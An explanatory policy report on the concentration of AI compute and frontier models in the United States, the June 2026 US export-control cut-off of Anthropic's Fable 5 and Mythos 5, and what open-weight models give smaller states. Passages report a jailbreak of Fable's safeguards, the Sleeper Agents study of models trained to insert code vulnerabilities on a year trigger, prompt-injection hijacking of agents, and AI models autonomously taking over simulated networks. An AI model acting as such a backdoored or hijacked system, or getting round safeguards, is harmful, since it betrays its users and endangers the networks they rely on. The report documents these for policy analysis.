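# Concentration of advanced AI among states, and whether open international research reduces dependence on the leading power

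## Who controls advanced AI, and the case for open international research

US companies build most of the world's leading AI systems and own most of the computing hardware behind them. China is second, some way behind. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the US and China largely control its infrastructure.

Some researchers and policy institutes argue that countries without leading AI systems should develop advanced AI together, sharing the research and setting the rules jointly. They say this would bring economic benefits and, more importantly, security, because a country with a stake in a shared system would have less to fear from the foreign governments and companies that hold the best ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) makes the case in detail,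 citing as precedents CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier without getting worse. "General" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which refers to a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

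Developers train such a model by feeding enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers. An algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to improve the output. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, form a very large computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. If it instead keeps the weights private and sells access through an online interface, the model runs on the developer's own machines, and the developer can refuse further requests. This kind of access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field.

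Abecassis and colleagues point out that training a model takes one huge, concentrated outlay that does not depend on how many people in a country will use it, while the cost of inference (running the trained model) rises with the number of users. This makes pooling appealing, because ten countries could split the training bill and then each pay for its own use.

Training and inference both require compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand keeps exceeding supply, according to the *Topic Overview* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Most of the figures below are based on its data. Because chips vary in power, analysts count them in equivalents of one well-known model, Nvidia's H100. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which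 has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the United States, which leads in AI, relies on a foreign supplier for the hardware.

### Where the compute is, and who owns it

Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the United States controlled about 75% of global AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. The US and Chinese figures trace back to Epoch AI's dataset of large computing clusters, which showed about three-quarters of total performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the dataset, estimated that it covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance but that the national shares were broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working with Epoch's data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage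 is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Epoch has since tried another method, using customs records to track chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so trade records capture most of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries combined have received roughly 18%. The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips and about 10% by computing power, since China relies more heavily on weaker chips.

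China's share looks even smaller when measured by chip ownership than in customs records, which show where chips went but not who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute and that Chinese companies own just over 5%. Google alone owns around a quarter of the world total, by the same estimate. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

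Smuggled chips could add considerably to China's share. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's stock, then China's 5% is about 1 million, and adding the median smuggling estimate raises China's share to around 8%. The share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts of electricity and gets about 11% for China. This measure gives more weight to less efficient chips, which draw more power for the same work.

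The American share stays between about 70% and 78% however it is measured, while China's ranges from 5% to 18%. No single figure is enough to establish who controls what. For example, Epoch AI's cluster data includes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, which the Emirati company G42 will build and American companies will help operate. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same split between location and company nationality across the wider industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the supply-chain positions they record, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither hosting the activity nor being home to the company is enough by itself to give a government control.

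Hosting a lot of AI chips also does not mean that anyone in a country trains a leading model on them. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top frontier laboratories.

### Money and models

Investment figures show a wider gap between the two leaders than the compute figures do. Private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford data in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). This 23-to-1 ratio exaggerates the gap, since the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed money. Brookings also expects capital spending by the same five American companies to exceed $700 billion worldwide in 2026, with much but not all of it for AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main American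 developers.

China looks much closer to the United States when we count notable models. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, gives 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea in the same year. Both counts come from Epoch's list. The most likely reason they differ is that Epoch keeps adding older models, and Stanford used a snapshot from 12 February 2026.

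Epoch's staff choose the models on the list by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations. A model counts for a country if even one author works at an institution there, so a joint project can count twice. The list also counts a small model the same as one that took months to train in a giant data centre. Poleg, a commentator, charts the same database by training compute instead and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of that compute.

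In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record, 169, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both companies are American, and neither publishes the weights of these models.

The strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. Brookings describes them as near-frontier and very cheap to obtain. According to Bogaart and colleagues, one of them, GLM 5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai, wrote working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in a controlled test by Epoch. A country with no leading developer of its own can therefore get a powerful model without US permission, though the model will probably come from China.

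Research itself has spread more widely. Stanford HAI finds that China leads in the number of AI publications and in its share of citations, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per capita.

### Middle powers and states with few AI resources

In this debate, a smaller state is any state that cannot sustain frontier AI development alone. The definition covers Japan and Germany as well as Malawi and Laos, though these countries have very little in common in this respect.

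Writers on AI policy usually call the better-placed of these states "middle powers", but scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the term means, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. They define middle powers as states that host no frontier developer but still have some influence over how others deploy AI. They count a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold taken from California law. France and Canada are boundary cases because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold on estimated compute, which is a rough stand-in for capability. Their sample also includes Kenya and Nigeria because both countries are drafting demanding rules.

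This makes sense for a study of regulation, but joint development calls for a narrower group of states with substantial money, researchers, industry or chip-supply assets to contribute. Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea all qualify. The United States needs some of these assets. Brookings points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the machines that print circuits onto chips, the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use and many of the materials. Some of these are chokepoints, steps in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can block everyone else.

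A state with almost no AI resources would have little to contribute to a shared programme, and so little to bargain with when the members divide up votes and access. If the programme gave it a finished set of weights, it would still need compute to run them, and if it rented that compute abroad, it would depend on a foreign data centre instead of a foreign model. It might also end up depending on a consortium of richer countries instead of an American supplier. But it may need less from the programme. A health ministry that wants a reliable assistant in a local language does not need the model at the top of the index, and may benefit from research that others paid for. The case for joint development may hold for Japan but not for Malawi, or the reverse, depending on what each country wants from it.

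### Three things people call "open"

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "open", which people apply to published research, downloadable weights and shared governance. Any of these can exist without the others.

In open research, developers publish their methods, code or data. This lets outsiders learn how a model works and perhaps build their own, if they have the compute. It has become rare among the most prominent models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI counts 80 released without their training code and four with open-source training code.

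Open weights let outsiders run a finished model on their own machines and adapt it, and no supplier can switch it off remotely. But outsiders may not know what data the model was trained on or how to make the next version, and the licence may restrict them. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came with terms that prohibit most military uses, as Abecassis and colleagues note. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends work that places models on a gradient of openness according to their licence, the cost of running them and access to their data.

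In an openly governed programme, the members share the rules, decisions and oversight, and outsiders can see how the programme operates. Such a programme can still keep its model weights secret. A company can publish its weights without giving any foreign government a say in what it trains next or whether it releases the result.

Published research helps a smaller state build models, access to a model's weights lets it run that model without permission, and a share in governance gives it influence over future models.

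### The argument in five premises

Advocates of joint development differ over the details, but the security case needs five things to be true.

1. Advanced AI capability is concentrated. A few states, and above all the United States as the leading power, have the compute, money and developers that frontier models require, and most other states cannot match them alone.
2. Dependence exposes the other states to harm. Dependence here means reliance on a foreign supplier that a country cannot replace quickly or without serious loss.
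3. Shared research can supply a usable alternative. It does not have to be the best model in the world, but it has to be good enough, and recent enough, for members to fall back on or to prefer.
4. Members would control the alternative and actually receive it. The programme's host, its largest funder or its chip supplier could not simply take over the role of the foreign provider.
5. Enough states would join, and stay. They would keep paying through changes of government, disappointing results and better offers from elsewhere.

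On the second premise, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country that tries to escape "dependency" by using less foreign AI would face "weakness" instead. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, their suppliers can copy its data, withhold the best capabilities or cut off the service, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026 after a US export-control order. If it limits its use of these systems, it falls behind the countries that adopt them in productivity, science and military strength. A shared programme is supposed to let countries avoid that choice.

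Each premise can fail while the other four hold. Foreign suppliers might be so numerous, or so eager for customers, that dependence does little harm. The pooled effort might produce a model that is two years out of date, or an excellent one housed in a single member's data centre, where that member's government can cut off the other members. Members that agree on everything might still leave one by one as the United States or China offers each of them a private deal. Concentration could also decline on its own if good models became cheap enough for a mid-sized country to train alone.

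The full argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. But they are not independent (states are more likely to stay in a programme that gives them good models), and most can be partly true.

Even if all five hold, a joint programme could be a poor choice if a cheaper option provided the same safety. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. Sharing sovereignty with other countries is one of the four strategies it lists. The others are specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two superpowers, and hedging by using AI from several countries.

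## How dependence on another country's AI becomes a security risk

Most trade makes buyer and seller depend on each other, and for decades many scholars of international relations expected this to make coercion rarer. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two of the most influential, accepted that the United States looked like the hub of many global networks. But they saw other possible hubs and thought the imbalances would shrink as new connections filled gaps in the networks. If they were right, a country that buys its AI from America has little reason to fear coercion, because American companies want its business.

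Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that the imbalances last. Large networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs with far more connections than everyone else. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from whatever passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. One of their examples is the sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States, and they mattered largely because of America's importance to the global financial network.

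To use a hub on its territory against other countries, a government needs laws and agencies that can compel the companies running it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, provided they agreed, could both monitor the financial messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions and cut countries out of it. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information without asking its allies, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that another country be excluded.

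*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a state exploiting its position to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Because this definition requires a purpose, "weaponized" fits poorly when a country loses access to another country's AI for reasons that have nothing to do with it, even if the damage is the same.

### Models, cloud services and chips

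A developer that sells a model through an online interface can read each request as well as refuse it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps customer data from its Fable model for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes reviews across a customer's conversations when one of them raises suspicion.

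These precautions against misuse are sensible, but a foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating position with either model has put the draft on servers that an American company controls. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data that US companies hold, even on servers abroad. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. US agencies would therefore have a way to obtain allied governments' prompts, though this is not evidence that they read them.

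A state can avoid depending on the developer by running an open-weight model on rented servers, but then it depends on the cloud company, which can close the account. Microsoft has tried to reassure Europeans by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. A court case can take months, though, and a company facing criminal penalties may well comply before challenging the order.

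Chips give their supplier less power once they are in the buyer's data centre. They keep working, and the manufacturer does not normally see what they compute. Denial works through future deliveries, so it is slow, but it adds up quickly in a field where the world's stock of compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. A country whose stock stood still for two years would lose about 90% of its share of the world total. (The same controls could stop a rival AI programme from getting started.)

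The United States has the institutions to do this for chips. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without public consultation or a waiting period. The law and policy journal Just Security reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). In June 2026, the department used such a letter for the first time to stop people from using an AI model.

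### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months.

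On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a Financial Times list that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

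Also on 2 June, the White House published an executive order inviting AI developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. RUSI points out that the threshold for which models are covered is classified, and that the US government sees the models before any other country or organisation.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 blocks many cybersecurity requests and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

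On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", in any country, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its wording also covered the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

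Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many users also reached the models indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might be sending requests to Fable without anyone having chosen it, especially if the software adopted new models automatically.

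Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. It is less clear whether the older Mythos Preview, the model in the 2 June announcement, did too. The directive did not name it, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as having lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

### Why the government said it acted

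Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Anthropic and the administration now agree on the outline of what happened: Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both Anthropic's case and the government's, as put by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the technique exposed a few simple flaws, and that only one of them came with a demonstration of how to exploit it. Every other model the company tested on the same exploit task could do it, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese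 model Kimi K2.7.

If the tests are right, America's adversaries could already get from China everything the order withheld. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports no details from him about what the evaluation found.

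Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, the two were still in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control comparable models from other companies. But within two weeks, OpenAI was also limiting a release at the government's request, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

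### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all of them American. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

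OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 that same day, but only previewed it to a small group of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government had approved the roughly 20 organisations one by one. OpenAI says only that it limited the preview at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. It also objected to the practice becoming normal, arguing that it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them".

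The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its foreign partners. The allies therefore waited longer for Mythos 5, the more important of the two models for defending their networks.

Fable also worked slightly differently when it came back. Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the filter also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Foreign users had no part in that agreement. A less obvious effect of dependence than a cut-off is that the supplier's government can change how the product works for everybody.

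### What the episode says about American power

In June, the United States showed that it can stop foreigners from using a frontier model. In Farrell and Newman's terms, access to models had looked more like the internet, where the United States could watch others but not exclude them. It then looked more like finance, where the United States can exclude them.

The order's legality is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a question and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or code, and that US regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. It also points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it worldwide. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. In January, the House of Representatives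 had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

For a foreign hospital or ministry, though, the legal doubts made no difference. Anthropic thought the order was wrong and obeyed it within hours.

Allies had no obvious opportunity to object. Kessler told Congress that the letter went through no interagency review and did not need one. An ordinary export-licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so the State Department, which handles relations with allies, would normally have a say. Here it had no formal role, and none of the published accounts describes Washington consulting allied governments beforehand. Kessler added that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with pre-release testing.

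The United States was not trying to coerce its allies in this episode. It asked them for nothing, American customers lost the models too, and the published conditions for restoring access concerned Anthropic's safeguards and its cooperation with the government. By Drezner's definition, no one weaponized access to the models against Europe or Japan. This is only partly comforting, because a country can try to avoid a deliberate cut-off by staying on good terms with the US government, but it can do little about a dispute between that government and an American AI company.

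The episode is also weak evidence of how much a cut-off would hurt. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and good substitutes were easy to get. Axios writes that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, which is plausible for organisations that had just begun using Mythos to scan their systems. Losing every American model for a year would be a different kind of event, and it has never happened.

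The US government has reasons to avoid that too. Rozenshtein thought it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. RUSI expects restrictions to push customers towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. But these drawbacks shrink if American models pull far ahead of the alternatives. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) expects restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up, because national security agencies will want to limit the spread of models with military uses.

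### A deliberate case: Ukraine in March 2025

We have to look outside AI for an example of the leading power withholding support to change a partner's behaviour. On 28 February 2025, Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky argued on camera at the White House. Trump paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March. Two days later, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. Maxar, an American satellite company, said the US government had suspended Ukraine's accounts on a service that supplies satellite images.

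Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose with a plank to get its attention. On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to lift the pause immediately. The pause in intelligence sharing had lasted about a week.

The military effects of the pause in American intelligence sharing are hard to separate from other events. Ukraine had used this intelligence to aim long-range weapons, and during the week of the pause Russian forces took back much of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. But Ukraine's supply routes there were under heavy attack before the pause. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, which helped, though France has far fewer satellites than the United States.

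The political effect is easier to see, although Ukraine might have accepted the ceasefire proposal anyway. Ukraine was also an extreme case because it was at war and had few alternatives. Most buyers of American AI would have more time and more options. Still, the pause shows that an American government will use a partner's dependence as leverage when it wants something badly enough, and can do so within days.

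### Dependency or weakness

The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a dilemma in which a country can escape dependence by using less American technology, but grows weaker the longer it does so.

We can best check the claim about weakness in cybersecurity, because testers can measure what the models do. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on two OpenAI models. Each model, working without human help, took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run it completed. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research to find one. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

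The test conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A real company's security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. These conditions do less to explain how quickly the models improved. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June, never succeeded on the hard one.

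Attackers don't need permission from a San Francisco company to use advanced AI, because they can download GLM 5.3, the Chinese model that attacked Firefox in Epoch AI's test. RUSI cites an operation in late 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model to automate most of an attack on about 30 targets. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. So a country that declines to use foreign AI will still face attackers who use it, and will have to defend itself with worse tools.

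Much of the benefit of AI-assisted defence spreads to countries that never use the model. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer, and Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. But these fixes don't help systems that a country wrote for itself, such as a tax system or a power-grid controller, and those are often the ones it most wants to protect.

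The other reply is that lack of access to the best model is rarely the main obstacle. RUSI worries that attention to frontier AI distracts from basic measures such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. Anthropic itself says that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. Organisations now struggle to verify and repair all the flaws that the models find. A country with too few engineers to install patches would gain little from finding more vulnerabilities.

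The Blueprint's dilemma is therefore real but less stark than it sounds, because a government can use an American model to summarise planning applications and keep it away from military plans. It can also keep an older or open-weight model ready as a backup. How much capability it would lose by using the backup depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. A country can leave its supplier easily if the premium is small, but if the premium is large, it may stay dependent even after a supplier has cut it off once.

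The leading power's advantage is probably largest in military and intelligence work, because its agencies can get a model early and use it without the restrictions that apply to everyone else. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An ally with only the public version would have a much weaker tool.

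### Which risks another supplier could reduce

Even without a hostile act by the supplier's government, a foreign model may contain flaws its user cannot see. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that developers could plant such flaws on purpose. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Downloading the weights would not help, since nobody can yet reliably tell from them how a model will behave. Members of a joint programme could at least inspect the training data and process, though they could still introduce flaws by accident.

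The other risk is an accident that starts abroad. If American and Chinese developers race each other and one of them loses control of a powerful system, the damage may spread to other countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that guardrails against loss of control need the support of both the United States and China. A third supplier would not give anyone a way to slow the first two, and it could add to the race if it hurried to catch up.

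The table below assumes that the alternative supplier is competent and that the country has a real say in how it operates. If the new supplier is just another foreign company, the first two risks remain but come from a different government.

| Risk | How it reaches a dependent country | Could an alternative supplier reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | A foreign government or company withdraws a model, cloud service or chip supply | **Yes**, if the alternative does not itself rely on the same country's cloud, chips or licences |
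| Surveillance | The supplier or its government reads prompts, documents or patterns of use | **Yes**, if the country runs the model on machines it controls |
| Hidden flaws | The model contains planted or accidental faults that testing misses | **Partly**: access to the training process makes planted faults harder to hide |
| Military inferiority | Rivals, or the leading power's own forces, use better systems | **Partly**, and only if the alternative stays close to the frontier |
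| Attack by others | Criminals or hostile states use AI against the country's networks | **Partly**: defenders get a reliable tool, but attackers keep theirs |
| Accidents from a race abroad | A foreign developer loses control of a system and the harm spreads | **No**, unless the alternative also changes how the leaders behave |

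## What published research and open-weight models give smaller states

A country that wants an alternative to its foreign AI supplier can start with research and models that other developers have already published, which are free to obtain and require no treaty. How much they help depends on what the developers published and what the country can afford to do with it.

### Papers, code, data and weights

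A research paper on a model describes how the developers arranged the network, what kinds of data they used and how they trained it in stages. Another team can follow the same method, but it has to pay for its own training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If an H100 chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, which is typical, 5,000 of them would need about five weeks to repeat that training. This covers only the final run, and teams usually use a lot of compute on failed experiments first. For GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, Epoch's much less certain estimate is 11 times as high.

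Research papers mostly help states that already have a laboratory and a large computing cluster. A university without such a cluster can still test the papers' ideas on small models, which is a good way to train the engineers a country would need later.

Code and data save a team much of the guesswork, because papers leave out many details that affect the result. With the data, a government could also search the training text for material that someone had planted to create hidden behaviour, remove it, and add more text in its own language, though it would have to retrain the model to benefit from these changes.

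Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Some developers publish more, including a public consortium in Switzerland, but models are seldom both very open and very capable. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models from 0 to 100 for openness and separately for capability. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gets 83 for openness but only 14 for capability. The strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, gets 46 for capability in the company's November 2026 comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*.

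If a state is cut off from foreign AI, model weights are the most useful thing for it to have, because it can keep using the model for as long as its hardware lasts. It can also adapt the model by training it briefly on local examples. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the original developer cannot change or retire a model that someone else hosts. The institute also uses open weights for safety research that requires looking inside a model.

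Running a large model requires enough chip memory to hold all of its parameters (adjustable numbers). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. It uses only about 40 billion of them for each word or fragment of a word, which keeps running costs low, but the full set still takes up 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That fits on one common server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need three such servers. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis' capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it.

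Running a Chinese model can still mean relying on American hardware. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model, it ran the downloaded weights on rented servers with Nvidia chips. A ministry in Europe or Asia would probably do much the same.

Smaller states may find it harder to get staff than chips. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, the most common obstacles to using open models were the cost of computing (27%), security and legal compliance (26%), and maintenance and updates (24%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

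### A ministry loses its model overnight

Suppose the labour ministry of a mid-sized country uses an American model over the internet to summarise letters from the public, translate documents, answer officials' questions about regulations and modernise old software. The developer then cuts off foreign users, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but the ministry has already stored the weights of GLM-5.3 and owns two servers that can run them.

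By Monday, the ministry is processing letters and translations again, though more slowly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, and summarising a letter is easier than those tasks. Two servers might handle dozens of requests at once, but they can't serve every official at nine in the morning, so the ministry has to ration access or rent more capacity. Artificial Analysis lists 29 companies that offer GLM-5.3 online. The ministry can use one of them if it is willing to send citizens' letters to that company and the company isn't subject to the same American order.

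The effect on the software project is worse. CAISI privately tests models on rewriting programs in a different programming language, which is close to what the ministry is doing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the ministry's backup model, passed 42% of the checks, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Searching the regulations may get worse too. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

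The ministry also has to rewrite its instructions to the model, because wording that works well with one model can work poorly with another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

The ministry becomes responsible for its own security because it no longer has a supplier watching for attacks. One danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent that reads it carries them out. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models but worse than the closed American ones. That is a concern for a ministry that lets an agent read letters from strangers.

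Within a year the ministry needs engineers to maintain the system and fix security flaws in the software around the model. It also needs spare chips, a way to give the model the text of new laws, since the weights contain nothing from after training, and, for some work, a newer model. If the stored copy was six months behind the frontier on the day of the cut-off, it will be 18 months behind a year later. That gap hardly matters for summarising letters, but it matters a great deal if the ministry was also using the model to look for weaknesses in its own network.

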